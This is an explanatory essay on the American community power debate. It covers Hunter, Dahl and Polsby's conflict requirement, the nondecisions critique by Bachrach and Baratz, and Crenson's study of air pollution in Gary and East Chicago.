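# Must Power Be Studied Through Visible Conflict? Polsby's Requirement and Its Critics

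## What was the dispute about power in American cities?

The community power debate, which ran mainly from the 1950s to the 1980s, was a dispute among American political scientists and sociologists over who governs American cities and how a researcher could find out. Some scholars found that a small group of businessmen ran the cities they studied. Their opponents, who were centred on Yale University and became known as pluralists, found that different people got their way on different matters and that no single group ran everything. Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961), the best-known pluralist study, opens with a puzzle that troubled both camps, which is who actually governs when nearly every adult may vote but some citizens have far more wealth, knowledge, social standing and access to officials than others.

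The dispute soon turned to method. Nelson Polsby, a student of Dahl's, argued for what is called the conflict requirement, that researchers should test claims about power on decisions in which the parties visibly want different things. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that powerful people can keep a matter from ever coming up for decision. The sociologist Steven Lukes added in 1974 that they can also win people's consent, so that no conflict arises. *Community Power Studies*, an encyclopedia entry on the debate, describes two sides that failed to address each other's claims. Pluralists could show that no small elite controlled a city like New Haven, their critics could show that poorer residents had little voice there, and both could be right. Interest in the debate faded after the 1970s, and in the 1980s many researchers turned from asking who governs to asking how officials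 and private interests manage to govern together.

### Hunter in Atlanta

Robert and Helen Lynd had already described how local business dominated Muncie, Indiana, in two books that called the town "Middletown". Floyd Hunter was the first to devote a whole study to a city's "power structure", a phrase he brought into social science. His *Community Power Structure* (1953) was about Atlanta, thinly disguised as "Regional City". He knew the city from running a neighbourhood club for poor boys there, a job he lost in 1948 after he let Henry Wallace, then a candidate for president, use a room for a speech against segregation.

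Hunter asked well-informed people who the powerful were, an approach later writers named the reputational method. Domhoff describes the steps in *Atlanta*. Hunter collected lists naming 175 leaders in business, government, civic life and "society". A panel of 14 people who knew the city well, most of them upper-middle-class professionals, picked the top leaders. Hunter kept the 40 names with the most votes and managed to interview 27 of them. He asked whom they considered the most important leaders, how well they knew the others on the list, and which two issues mattered most to the city. Five people not on the list drew four or more nominations, so he added them. He then put most of the same questions to 34 leaders of the Black community and to 14 planners and welfare workers.

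Most of the people Hunter interviewed believed that a small number of people held power in Atlanta, chiefly the owners, top executives and corporate lawyers of the biggest banks, department stores and other firms. These men lived in the same neighbourhood, belonged to the same clubs and sat on one another's boards. A new policy usually began as talk over lunch. Its backers tried it out on other "crowds" of businessmen, then perhaps in a private discussion group such as the "49 club", and the public heard of it only after the businessmen had settled the main points. The Chamber of Commerce often made the formal proposal. The banking crowd might lead on one matter and the utility crowd on another, and Hunter did not claim that a single boss or pyramid ran the city. He also noticed that the businessmen often dropped an idea if it looked likely to stir up resistance. The public was therefore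 not entirely powerless, since residents who might have resisted had some effect on policy even when they did nothing.

Hunter also found in his interviews that people wanted different things. Of the 26 top leaders who answered the question about issues, 23 named the downtown business association's plan for growth. Black leaders named better schools and housing. But Hunter did not follow a series of government decisions to see who got what they wanted.

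That gap was the pluralists' main complaint. They said a reputation for power might come from newspaper publicity or a single success, and that the choice of informants or the wording of the questions might bias the result. In a 1958 article that Lukes (2005) quotes at length in *Power*, Dahl found it "astounding" that neither Hunter nor C. Wright Mills, whose *The Power Elite* (1956) made a similar argument about the whole country, had seriously tried to examine specific cases. Domhoff, who openly sides with Hunter, answers with a later study of Atlanta by the pluralist M. Kent Jennings. The reputational method led Jennings to 23 of Hunter's top 27 people, and when he traced actual issues, he found that most of those with a reputation for influence had exerted it on at least one issue. The method therefore does seem to find influential people, but even an accurate list of names cannot show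 whether they run the city.

### Dahl's definition of power

Checking whether people reputed to be powerful really are requires a definition of power. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A and B may be individuals, groups, offices or governments.

The definition rests on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if A had not acted. Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right-hand side of the road. Every driver complies, but nobody would say that he has power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. If a policeman at a crossing where most traffic goes straight ahead sends all of it down a side street, he does have power over the drivers. An onlooker would see drivers obey in both cases, and could tell the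 cases apart only by knowing where the cars would have gone without the order.

Dahl also gave the idea a measure. Let *p*₁ be the probability that B does a certain thing if A takes some step, and *p*₂ the probability that B does it if A does not. The amount of A's power, with respect to that step and that response, is

*M* = *p*₁ − *p*₂.

Suppose a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays if his teacher leaves him alone, and a 99% chance if the teacher threatens to fail him. Then *M*, the difference between the two probabilities, is 0.98. If the probabilities are equal, *M* is zero and A has no power over B in that matter, even if B seems to obey faithfully. On the street corner, both probabilities are close to one, so *M* is about zero.

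Two further conditions are easy to overlook. A's act must come before B's response, and the two must be connected. Dahl imagines a company whose top officials comply at once whenever the president announces a new policy, but the head of the sales department has proposed each policy to him beforehand. An investigator who looked only at the president's orders and the officials' compliance would wrongly conclude that the president runs the firm.

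Under the formula, A has power over B if B would have done something else without A, even if B complies gladly. But the formula is hard to use on a real city, since nobody can watch the same council vote twice, once with the mayor's pressure and once without it. Dahl foresaw this problem and expected researchers to need working substitutes for the definition, which would differ from one study to the next. Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, argues that the whole debate was really about such substitutes, and points out that Bachrach and Baratz never cite the 1957 article. His reading helps explain much of the later argument, in which scholars who could accept the same idea of power still disagreed about what would count as evidence of it.

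### How Dahl counted in New Haven

In *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy*, Domhoff summarizes the methods by saying that reputational researchers ask who stands out and decisional researchers ask who wins. Dahl asked who wins in three issue areas in New Haven, Connecticut: urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. According to the American Philosophical Society (2018), he supervised three sample surveys and drew on 46 long interviews with participants in important city decisions. His graduate students conducted many of the interviews.

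A decision study like this one reconstructs particular decisions to see whose proposals prevailed. Knowt's study notes, *Notes on Lukes*, outline how Dahl did the counting. For each decision, he established who had started a proposal that went through, who had vetoed a proposal, and whose proposal the others had turned down. He recorded these as "successes" and "defeats" beside the participants' names and ranked those with the highest proportion of successes as the most influential. The count is a proxy for a counterfactual. If the city adopts an official's plan, the researcher infers that things would have gone differently without that official. That is usually a fair guess, but it fails where somebody else was ready to propose the same plan.

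Dahl found that only a few people in each area had much direct influence, by which he meant success in starting or vetoing proposals. According to Baldwin's summary, the most influential people differed from one area to the next. Dahl also thought that most citizens had moderate indirect influence, even if they never proposed anything, because elected leaders constantly keep voters' real or imagined wishes in mind. He admitted that he could not measure this indirect influence, partly because leaders also shape what voters want. Bachrach and Baratz attacked the measure based on starting and vetoing proposals, which was only one of six measures of influence that Baldwin counted in the book.

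Dahl thought the evidence was good enough to reject the idea of a secret business elite, because none of the fifty prominent citizens interviewed for the study had even hinted at one. Domhoff later disputed this in *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, using archives and Dahl's own interview transcripts. In one transcript, a redevelopment official put the city's largest bank "at the top of the power structure".

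### Preferences, interests and unused power

Two distinctions caused trouble throughout the debate. One is between preferences and interests. A preference is what people say they want, or show by their actions that they want. An interest is what is good for them. The two often match, but they can differ. Householders may ask the city for the lowest possible water rate without knowing that the old pipes, which a higher rate would pay to replace, are putting lead into their water. They prefer cheap water, but they have an interest in their health as well as in saving money.

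According to Lukes, the pluralists treated interests as preferences that people had made public by taking a stand on a policy or lobbying for it. Researchers therefore did not have to judge what was good for other people, but they also did not count a harm as a conflict of interests if nobody complained about it. Dahl preferred to define "power" and "interest" separately. In a passage Baldwin quotes, he argued that scholars who do this can still say everything worth saying about how the two are related. Baldwin reports that Lukes once defined power as always harming the person subject to it, but abandoned that definition in 2005 and named teaching, parenting and seat belts as cases in which power may benefit that person.

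Having power also differs from exercising it. A mayor who has the right to veto any ordinance still has that power in a year when she vetoes nothing. Mills thought it mattered less whether the people at the top made a given decision than that they were in a position to make it, and he counted their failure to act as an act in itself. The pluralists, on Lukes's account, came close to identifying power with its exercise. They had a practical reason, since a researcher can date an act and check who performed it. But a researcher who only counts vetoes can't distinguish the mayor's quiet year from one in which she had no veto to use. Dahl's definition doesn't require equating power with its exercise, because it refers to what A *can* get B to do, which includes power that A is holding in reserve.

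### Four kinds of decision

A decision is contested if somebody voices opposition to it. For example, a city council might vote seven to five to clear a block of houses for a car park, after residents speak against the plan at the meeting. Dahl's count works best in cases like this, where each side's wishes and the result are on record.

A decision is uncontested if nobody voices opposition, whatever the reason. For example, a council might approve the yearly library budget without objection from any member, official or resident. Everyone may agree, hardly anyone may have read the budget, or those who dislike it may think complaining is useless. Dahl encountered a good deal of this silence in New Haven. He found that before 1953, separate sets of leaders controlled separate areas of policy and kept out of one another's way, with a strong presumption in favour of leaving things as they were.

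Routine decisions come from applying a standing rule or habit, without fresh deliberation. For example, a clerk renews a food stall's licence because the owner has paid the fee and passed the inspection, without considering whether the stall should be there. Hunter thought that much of the power in Atlanta had come to work this way, and wrote, in a passage Lukes reproduces, that obedience to the leaders' decisions "becomes habitual".

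In a delegated decision, one party leaves the matter to another. For example, a city council might let its engineer choose which streets to repave. It might review her list each spring and keep the right to change it, or it might leave the choice entirely to her. Dahl describes something close to this among political leaders, which he called a coalition of chieftains. Each chief defers to the others in their own domains and expects the same in return.

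The four kinds of decision overlap, because only "contested" and "uncontested" depend on whether anyone objects. "Routine" describes how someone makes a decision, and "delegated" describes who makes it. Renewing the food stall's licence is routine. It is also delegated if the council wrote the rule and left the clerk to apply it, and it is uncontested until a neighbour complains about the smell. The decision is then contested, though the clerk may still apply the same rule in the same way.

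## What did Polsby and Dahl require, and why?

Polsby and Dahl built their test on contested decisions and gave their reasons in a few texts published between 1957 and 1963. Polsby made the general argument in a 1960 article and in his book *Community Power and Political Theory* (1963), whose main passages Lukes quotes. Dahl designed a test for one claim, that a ruling elite governs a community, in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958). Neither wrote a single rule for every statement about power, so readers have to piece the conflict requirement together from several passages, some stricter than others.

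### Polsby's argument

Polsby began by defining "power", "influence" and "control" alike as one actor's capacity to do something that affects another actor and changes the likely course of specified future events. This is close to Dahl's definition of power as a difference between two probabilities. Because the events must be specified, a researcher has to name them, for instance whether the city will build its new school on the east side, and cannot simply say that bankers are important.

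Power is a capacity and cannot be observed directly, so Polsby told researchers to study what people actually did, either by watching them or by reconstructing events from documents, informants and newspapers. If twenty people say that a banker is powerful, the researcher learns only what they believe about him. Minutes showing that he spoke against the east-side school, and that the board then moved it, give the researcher a record of something he did and what followed.

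Most of what people do has no bearing on power, so Polsby had to say what researchers should study. He thought power was easiest to picture in decision-making, where a researcher can find out who prevailed. He preferred decisions in which the participants directly opposed one another, arguing that direct conflict comes closest to "an experimental test of their capacities to affect outcomes".

To see what he had in mind, suppose a bank and a neighbourhood association both want streetlights on a certain road, and the council installs them. The result would look the same if the council listened only to the bank, if it listened only to the association, or if it had planned the lights anyway. Now suppose the bank wants the road widened and the association wants it left alone. The council can't please both, so its choice is some evidence of whose wishes count for more. Researchers design experiments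 so that rival explanations predict different results, and a conflict can create similar conditions without anyone planning it.

The pluralists also distrusted other kinds of evidence. Domhoff (2007), in *C. Wright Mills, Power Structure Research, and the Failures of Mainstream Political Science*, lists four signs of power that researchers use: who has most of what people value, who holds the key positions, who wins decisions, and who has a reputation for power. According to Domhoff, the pluralists objected that an unequal distribution of wealth might be partly an accident, or the result of events in another country, and that people in high positions might be figureheads. Dahl considered the few business leaders who took part in New Haven's redevelopment to be figureheads. Domhoff accepts that such errors can occur, but doubts that they could explain the very unequal distribution of wealth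 in the United States or the steady flow of corporate leaders into the cabinet. He would rather combine several imperfect signs than rely only on who wins decisions.

Polsby's approach appealed to people partly because it looked scientific. Richard Merelman, who defended the pluralists, wrote that their method seemed to give reliable conclusions of the kind science demands. Domhoff calls this a bid for respectability, borrowed from behaviourist psychologists. He may be right about the motive, but that would not show the argument is wrong.

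### Dahl's test for a ruling elite

Dahl's 1958 test has three parts, which Lukes reproduces. A researcher can strictly test the hypothesis of a ruling elite only if:

1. the supposed elite is a well-defined group;
2. there is a fair sample of key political decisions in which the elite's preferences run counter to those of any other likely group;
3. in those cases, the elite's preferences regularly prevail.

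The wording is slightly off, because the last item is the result that would support the hypothesis, so it can't also be a condition for testing it. If an elite loses every time, the hypothesis has still been tested, and it has failed.

A group is well defined if the researcher could list its members before looking at who won. "The directors of the five largest banks" would meet this test, but "the people who really matter" would not, because the researcher could add whoever had won.

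The demand for a fair sample continues a complaint Dahl made in 1957 about a study of "a large Southern city", plainly Hunter's. Hunter had asked his informants to name the ten leaders they would choose for a project that needed the backing of leaders nearly everyone would accept. Dahl pointed out that the question didn't distinguish between local taxes, schools and bringing in new industry, so the answers would look the same whether one small group was powerful on everything or different leaders were powerful on different matters. Sampling several kinds of decision lets a researcher tell these two situations apart.

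The phrase "any other likely group" makes Dahl's condition hard to meet. If the bankers want a new hospital, the council opposes it, and the city builds it, the bankers seem to have beaten the council. But if most voters also wanted the hospital, the result is equally consistent with voters getting their way. Taken literally, Dahl's condition requires decisions in which the bankers stand alone against every plausible rival at once, and few cities would have many of those. Several decisions could together serve the same purpose, with the bankers opposing the council in one and the voters in another.

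Dahl similarly held that an issue can count as "key" only if it involves actual disagreement in preferences among two or more groups. He called this a necessary condition, "though possibly not a sufficient" one. He had reason to be cautious, since a group could win a months-long quarrel over the colour of the town hall doors without running the town. Lukes describes the key issues in these studies as ones that affect large numbers of citizens.

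If the same five families won every important dispute in a town, Dahl's test would show it. Lukes, who disagrees with the pluralists on much else, rejects the charge, sometimes made by critics, that their method could only produce pluralist results. But he argues that the test may show pluralism in places where a different way of looking for power would not.

### Hidden leaders and "real" interests

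The rule was partly a defence against theories that no evidence could refute. Dahl opens *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* with the popular belief that "they" run things, whether "they" are old families, bankers, the City Hall machine or a party boss behind the scenes. He grants that the belief is simple and dramatic, and makes the believer feel like an insider. It also has the advantage that people can state it in a form that is "virtually impossible to disprove".

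Someone who believes in a ruling elite can always answer contrary evidence by naming a different elite. Suppose a researcher finds that the mayor and the council often disagree, and so do not look like a ruling elite. The believer can answer that they are only a front for the bankers. If the researcher then finds that the bankers lost two tax votes and are divided about a third, the believer can propose another group behind the bankers, and so on without end. Dahl called this an infinite regress of explanations.

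It can be reasonable to look for a hidden leader behind a visible one. In Dahl's example of the company president, the head of sales really was such a leader. The problem arises when researchers treat every failure to find the elite as a reason to look for it somewhere else. Naming the group in advance prevents this. If the bankers were supposed to rule and they regularly lose, the claim about the bankers is false, and a claim about another group needs its own evidence. Conflict matters here simply because a group can be seen to lose only when it wanted something different from what happened.

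Polsby's worry about interests was part of his argument against "stratification theory", the view that a community's class structure explains who governs it. Manley (1983), in *Neo-Pluralism*, lists five propositions that Polsby rejected under that name. The first two are that the upper class rules local life and that political and civic leaders are subordinate to it. Manley adds that the five propositions mix elite theory with class theory, which one might want to judge separately.

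Suppose a class theorist predicts that mill workers and mill owners will oppose each other over property tax, because the tax pays for the schools that the workers' children attend. The workers then campaign beside the owners for a lower tax. The theorist could accept that the prediction failed, or he could say that the workers have a "real" interest in the higher tax but suffer from false class consciousness, meaning that they fail to see their interest as a class. Polsby complained that if the second answer is always available, nothing the workers do can count against the theory. He proposed taking people's behaviour at face value, so that disagreement within a class would count as a conflict of interests within it, and agreement between classes as a harmony of interests between them.

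The complaint is strong against a theorist who brings in false consciousness only after the prediction has failed, but weaker against one who says beforehand what the interest is and how to measure it. In the lead pipe case, a blood test would show the harm whatever the householders thought about the water rate, so a researcher who reports it isn't inventing interests for them. She would still need separate evidence that somebody had power over the householders, since people can overlook lead in their water without being misled.

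Polsby's proposal also goes further than his complaint requires. If researchers can't tell why two classes agree, they can say so. If they call the agreement a harmony of interests, they are making a claim about the people involved, and agreement alone doesn't prove that claim either.

### Two disputes against eight agreements

Numbers make the logic of testing on conflicts easier to judge. Suppose a town has ten decisions on record and there are two hypotheses about who runs it. In the first, the business elite decides, and whatever it wants has a 0.9 chance of happening. In the second, the council decides, and whatever it wants has the same chance. The remaining 0.1 allows for accidents, such as a contractor going bankrupt.

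In eight of the decisions, the elite and the council wanted the same thing and got it. In the other two they wanted opposite things, and the elite won both times. If the decisions are independent of one another, the chances multiply:

| Decisions | Chance of this result if the elite decides | Chance if the council decides | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight agreed, all going the agreed way | 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43 | 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43 | 1 to 1 |
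| Two contested, both won by the elite | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.1² = 0.01 | 81 to 1 |

Both hypotheses predicted the eight agreed results equally well, so those results give no reason to prefer either, and eighty more like them would not help. The two disputes favour the elite hypothesis by 81 to 1, because it predicts elite victories, while under the other hypothesis both victories would have to be accidents.

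The ratio of 81 to 1 measures how strongly the evidence favours the elite hypothesis, not the odds that the elite really decides. Someone who first thought the council nine times as likely as the elite to be in charge should end up with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the elite. If the elite had won one dispute and lost the other, the ratio would have been 1 to 1. The ratio also depends on the chance of success that each hypothesis gives its favoured party. If that chance were only 0.6, two elite victories would produce a ratio of just 2.25 to 1. And if the two disputes were really one quarrel that came to a vote twice, the researcher would have little more than one piece of evidence.

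The agreed decisions can't help a researcher choose between the elite and the council, but they can help test other hypotheses. Suppose the state government decides the town's affairs without regard to what anyone there wants, so that local wishes come true about half the time by coincidence. The probability of eight results in a row that match local wishes would then be 0.5⁸, or about 0.004, compared with 0.43 under each of the first two hypotheses. The eight results therefore count against the state government by about 110 to 1, although nobody in the town disagreed about any of them. To compare two parties' power, a researcher needs cases in which those parties want different things, but other questions can need other cases.

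### Why a political fight is only a rough experiment

*Experimentation in Political Science*, a handbook introduction, defines an experiment as a deliberate test of a causal claim, typically with random assignment to conditions. To test a bank's power this way, a researcher would take similar proposals, randomly choose which ones the bank should oppose, and compare the outcomes of the two groups. No bank would agree to this, and in a real city the bank chooses what to oppose, perhaps only when it expects to win. The researcher sees only one outcome for each decision.

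The effect of the bank's opposition is therefore hard to separate from other causes. A plan the bank opposed may have failed because it cost too much, or because the governor also disliked it. People in a dispute also don't always ask for what they want. A developer who hopes for eight storeys may apply for twelve. If the permit allows eight, a researcher who reads only the application and the permit will record a defeat.

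Dahl had run into a related difficulty in the United States Senate, which keeps far better records than most cities. He described a study, carried out with James March and a third author named Nasatir, that tried to rank 34 senators by their influence over foreign policy and over tax and economic policy between 1946 and 1954. Ideally, a researcher would know three probabilities for each senator: the chance *p*₁ that a bill passes if he works for it, the chance *p*₂ that it passes if he works against it, and the chance *p*₃ that it passes if he does nothing. His power when he supports bills is *p*₁ − *p*₃, and his power when he opposes them is *p*₃ − *p*₂. Added together, these give

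*M*\* = *p*₁ − *p*₂.

The sum is convenient because *p*₃, the hardest of the three to find out, cancels. But nobody had kept systematic records of what senators did before a vote, so the researchers had to treat each senator's recorded vote as a sign of what he had done earlier.

This led to what Dahl called the problem of the chameleon. A senator might take no position in advance, guess which side will win and vote with it. If he always guesses correctly, every bill he votes for passes and every bill he votes against fails. His *p*₁ is then 1 and his *p*₂ is 0, so he gets the highest possible score without changing any result. The study actually used a more elaborate method that compared senators two at a time, but it still relied on recorded votes and so could not have identified such a senator.

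A divided roll call records how each legislator voted in an open conflict, but that can be too little to establish power. A chameleon, who guesses which side will win and votes with it, builds a winning record without influencing the result. The researcher therefore also needs evidence that a person's action came before the result and helped to bring it about. Dahl's count in New Haven gave some protection against this mistake, because a chameleon starts no proposals, but it relied on accounts of who had started what. Domhoff points out that politicians routinely take credit for some things and blur their part in others, because they have to keep different groups of supporters happy. He thinks researchers can seldom trust the record of who won unless they have archives or later accounts from people who were in the room.

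Even so, agreed decisions are no better a guide to who is stronger. Politicians take credit for popular projects too, and when everybody wants the same thing, the researcher lacks even the conflicting wishes that made the two disputes in the example informative. So Polsby's comparison holds in a modest form. A conflict is a poor experiment, but it is usually the closest thing to one available for comparing two parties' power.

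### How strict was the rule?

The conflict requirement could mean any of these things:

- **Conflict as part of power:** power exists only where people's preferences conflict.
- **Conflict as the only proof:** power may exist elsewhere, but researchers can establish it only where preferences conflict.
- **Conflict as the best starting point:** researchers can find evidence of power elsewhere too, but conflicts are the best cases to study first.

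These three views of conflict lead to different conclusions about the same decision. Suppose a council adopts its engineer's design for a bridge and nobody objects. If conflict is part of power, the engineer exercised no power. If conflict is the only proof of power, she may have exercised some, but no researcher could establish it. If conflict is only the best starting point for studying power, a researcher might study the town's disputes first and then return to the bridge with other evidence, such as letters showing that the council had not considered building one until she suggested it.

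The definitions count against making conflict part of power. As Lukes observes, Dahl's and Polsby's both require only that A does or can affect what B does. Dahl wrote in 1957 that his measure is independent of what A intends. He imagined a father who asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn. The son would otherwise have stayed, but the request always makes him go swimming. The measure gives the father negative power over his son, although he gets the opposite of what he wants. A measure that ignores what A wants can hardly depend on a conflict between what A and B want. Dahl brought A's preferences into the definition in 1976, following a book by his student Jack Nagel. According to Baldwin, he wanted to take better account of anticipated reactions, where B acts on what A would want without waiting for A to do anything. That change made room for more kinds of quiet influence without adding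 a requirement of conflict.

The reading that Polsby and Dahl accepted only conflict as proof of power has better support, nearly all of it from the 1958 article. Dahl says there that a strict test is possible "only if" the elite's preferences run counter to those of other groups, and he makes disagreement a necessary feature of a key issue. But the test was for the claim that one group rules, which implies that it gets its way against everybody else. As in the town with ten decisions, a researcher can't check that claim without cases in which the others wanted something different. The claim that the engineer influenced the bridge is much narrower. It requires evidence of what the council would have done without her, which needn't include an opponent.

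Dahl seems to have accepted this in his New Haven book. Lukes quotes a sentence in which Dahl gives a rough test of a person's influence: how often that person successfully starts an important policy over opposition, vetoes a policy that others have started, or starts one "where no opposition appears". Dahl therefore counts success in an uncontested decision as evidence of influence. Lukes thinks the sentence contradicts Dahl's framework, and calls it an insight that the pluralist method can't use.

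If Dahl meant the 1958 test to cover all claims about power, he broke his own rule three years later, but the two passages are consistent if he meant it only for claims about a ruling elite. The questions that guided the New Haven study favour the narrower reading. In *Who Governs?*, Dahl asks how important decisions are made, what kinds of people have the greatest influence on them, and whether leaders stick together or "divide, conflict, and bargain". Conflict is a possible finding here, and none of the questions is limited to decisions that somebody opposed.

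Polsby's position is harder to determine. In his argument about experiments, he says that one can picture power "most easily" in decisions, and that finding out who prevails in them seems "the best way" to learn who has more of it. This comparative wording suggests that he is recommending where to start. But he treats agreement between classes as harmony, which leaves little reason to go on to look for power where people agree.

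Baldwin defends Dahl against the broader charge that his idea of power was too narrow. He argues that the critics mistook one of the six measures in the New Haven book for Dahl's 1957 concept. He has good evidence that Dahl knew about less visible kinds of power. In 1953, Dahl and Charles Lindblom had already written about control over agendas and over how other people see their situation. In a 1971 review of the dispute, Frederick Frey found the New Haven book full of remarks on political myths, "nonissues" and rules that favour one side. For the Italian translation of a textbook, Dahl showed how to derive some 14,000 types of influence.

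According to Baldwin, Lukes has since admitted that the 1957 concept covers control over agendas and the shaping of people's wants. Lukes answers that the concept is too broad to have guided the work in New Haven, and that a concept of power ought to guide research. Baldwin replies that a definition only has to identify what it names, and that researchers can get their questions from anywhere, including curiosity and the wish to change society. Baldwin has the stronger argument about the definition. His defence of the method is weaker, because he doesn't discuss the 1958 article, where Dahl made disagreement a condition of a key issue. Frey's examples don't remedy this either. Dahl could remark on a nonissue in New Haven, but an issue that nobody managed to raise had no proposer, veto or winner, so it added nothing to his count of successes and defeats.

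## Does the method miss issues that are kept out of politics?

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz thought the pluralists' method had a serious gap because it missed issues that never came up for decision. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), they distinguished the power to prevail in a decision, which the pluralists studied, from the power to confine decisions to "safe" matters, so that nothing harmful to the powerful comes up. They accepted the pluralists' criticisms of Hunter and his followers, but thought both camps' assumptions settled their conclusions in advance.

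A count of decisions could mislead by leaving out issues that never come to a vote. Suppose the residents of a town want twelve changes that its largest employer opposes. The employer's friends on the council keep eight of them off the agenda, and the employer loses three of the four votes that are held. A count like Dahl's would give the employer a success rate of 25%. If the researcher also counted the eight changes kept off the agenda, the rate would be 75%, because the employer stopped nine of the twelve. Although the researcher recorded all four votes correctly, they are a poor sample of the changes the employer wanted to stop.

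Bachrach and Baratz looked for something similar in New Haven. Dahl had written that the city's "Economic Notables", who controlled much of its business and property, mainly wanted to keep taxes down. Their best means of doing so were the mayor and the Board of Finance, to which mayors appointed businessmen to win the confidence of business. A tight budget limits what the schools can do, but as *Two Faces of Power* points out, Dahl discussed tax rates only in general terms. He didn't examine the board's decisions or how they affected the schools.

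The two critics also doubted that the Notables cared much about schools or party nominations, since many lived in the suburbs. Wolfinger replied in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* (1971) that about a third lived in the city and that the rest still had property there to protect. Having property in the city gave them a reason to care about taxes, but a less obvious reason to care about nominations for alderman.

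### Mobilization of bias

Bachrach and Baratz took their central idea from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who argued in *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960) that every form of political organization favours some conflicts and suppresses others, because "organization is the mobilization of bias". In *Power and Poverty* (1970), which Lukes quotes, Bachrach and Baratz defined the mobilization of bias as a set of values, beliefs, rituals and procedures that regularly benefit some groups at the expense of others. The groups that benefit are usually a minority, but Bachrach and Baratz thought opponents of the Vietnam War had met a bias that favoured the majority.

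*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) takes an example from Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman's study of a small rural town given the name "Springdale". The school administrators had serious grievances but kept quiet, because the town traditionally settled every issue by unanimous vote, rural values dominated, and most leaders were not professionals. Nobody had rejected what the administrators wanted, or even considered it. A unanimity rule protects existing arrangements because one person's refusal can stop a change, even though the rule sounds fair to everyone.

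Sometimes this kind of bias is easy to see, as when senators use the rules to stop a bill from reaching a vote by talking at length. But Bachrach and Baratz thought that when people use the rules most successfully, a researcher can't trace the result to a decision on any particular issue.

### How a demand can be stopped

At first, Bachrach and Baratz contrasted nondecisions with decisions. In 1963, they described a nondecision-making situation as one in which values, rules, existing power relations or force keep grievances from becoming issues that call for a decision. They distinguished this from deciding not to act. For example, a council that votes to leave a road unpaved has made a decision, but it hasn't made one if it never hears from the people who live on the road.

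By 1970, they had turned the nondecision into a kind of decision, one that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the values or interests of the person making it. They said that such a decision could stop a demand at several stages. Suppose tenants in a poor district want the city to inspect rented houses for damp. The landlords and their allies could stop them:

1. **Before anyone voices the demand.** A landlord evicts a tenant who complained about something else, and the others decide to say nothing about the damp.
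2. **While the demand is still covert.** The tenants complain to one another, but a warning from the landlord's agent keeps them from going to the council.
3. **Before the demand reaches the people who could grant it.** The tenants send a petition, and the council's chairman refers it to a committee that never meets.
4. **After the decision.** The council orders the inspections but hires no inspectors.

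A decision study could detect the missing committee meeting and the missing inspectors if the researcher followed petitions before the vote and rules after it. The tenants who never wrote to anyone are much harder to find. The researcher would have to talk to them, and would first need a reason to look in that district.

### The grievance condition

Polsby asked how researchers should choose among things that did not happen, since every event has infinitely many alternatives. One satisfactory answer, he thought, was to study outcomes that a significant number of people in the community wanted but did not get. He added that the New Haven method had a reasonable chance of detecting those outcomes if people openly pursued them. He objected to letting outsiders choose outcomes that residents didn't think important.

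Bachrach and Baratz gave an answer close to Polsby's. They told researchers to find out whether the people whom the mobilization of bias seems to disadvantage have grievances. A covert grievance has not become a political issue, as an overt one has, but a researcher can still observe it, as Vidich and Bensman did when they learned of the Springdale administrators' complaints. Bachrach and Baratz therefore still disagreed with Polsby mainly about people who want something but don't openly pursue it. They thought such people could be the best evidence of power, but a researcher who starts from proposals and vetoes is likely to miss them.

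Bachrach and Baratz say that a researcher who finds no grievance of either kind must presume that people agree with the existing distribution of benefits. On that presumption, nondecision-making is impossible. They also say that where everyone appears to accept the status quo, nobody can tell empirically whether the agreement is genuine. As Lukes observes, they seem unsure whether power without conflict is impossible or only undetectable.

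Bachrach and Baratz had been more definite in 1963, when they defined power as requiring a conflict of interests or values. The person who complies must also do so for fear of losing something he values more than what he would gain by refusing. In their example, an armed sentry orders a man in uniform to halt. The man halts, but only because he is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries. He would have halted even if the sentry had been unarmed, so they conclude that the sentry exercised no power over him. Bachrach and Baratz call it authority when the two sides agree.

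Unlike Dahl's 1957 definition of power, Bachrach and Baratz's requires conflict, so it is stricter in that respect. They disagreed with the pluralists about where researchers may look for conflict, and they included complaints that never reach a public meeting.

### Gary and East Chicago

Matthew Crenson tried to show that researchers could explain political inaction with ordinary evidence. In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), he asked why many American cities were slow to make an issue of their dirty air. According to Lukes, Crenson first checked whether the slower cities had cleaner air or different kinds of residents, and found that neither fully explained the differences.

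He then compared two neighbouring cities in Indiana that were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. US Steel had built Gary and dominated it, and the city also had a strong party organization. East Chicago had several steel companies, and it had no strong party organization when it passed its ordinance.

Crenson argued that US Steel affected the air pollution issue in Gary at three points. For a long time nobody raised it, because people expected the company to oppose controls (a case of anticipated reactions). When activists began to press for an ordinance, they couldn't get the company to take a clear position. One of them recalled that the executives would agree that air pollution was terrible and then do nothing either way. He wished there had been a fight, because "something might have been accomplished".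 The issue finally emerged largely because the state or federal government threatened to act, and Crenson concluded that US Steel then influenced the content of the ordinance without taking any action on it.

The two cities alone can't show how much of the delay was due to the company, because they also differed in their party organizations. Crenson therefore also analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. He compared how far the pollution issue had developed with industry's reputation for power, its public stand on dirty air and the strength of the local party.

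| Situation in the city | What Crenson found |
|---|---|
| Industry has a reputation for power | The pollution issue tends not to flourish |
| Industry is silent about dirty air | The issue is less likely to survive |
| The party organization is strong | The issue usually does worse |
| The party is strong and industry has a high reputation for power | The strong party improves the issue's chances |
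| Business and industrial development is a local concern | Dirty air tends to receive less attention |

Crenson explained the results for parties by how the benefits and costs of clean air are distributed. Everyone breathes the cleaner air, so a party cannot offer it as a special benefit in return for support, while the costs fall on a few firms with good reason to resist. Where industry seems powerful, however, a strong party may take up pollution to bargain for industry's influence. The result for development also counts against the pluralist view that issues rise and fall independently, because it suggests that promoting one issue may push another aside.

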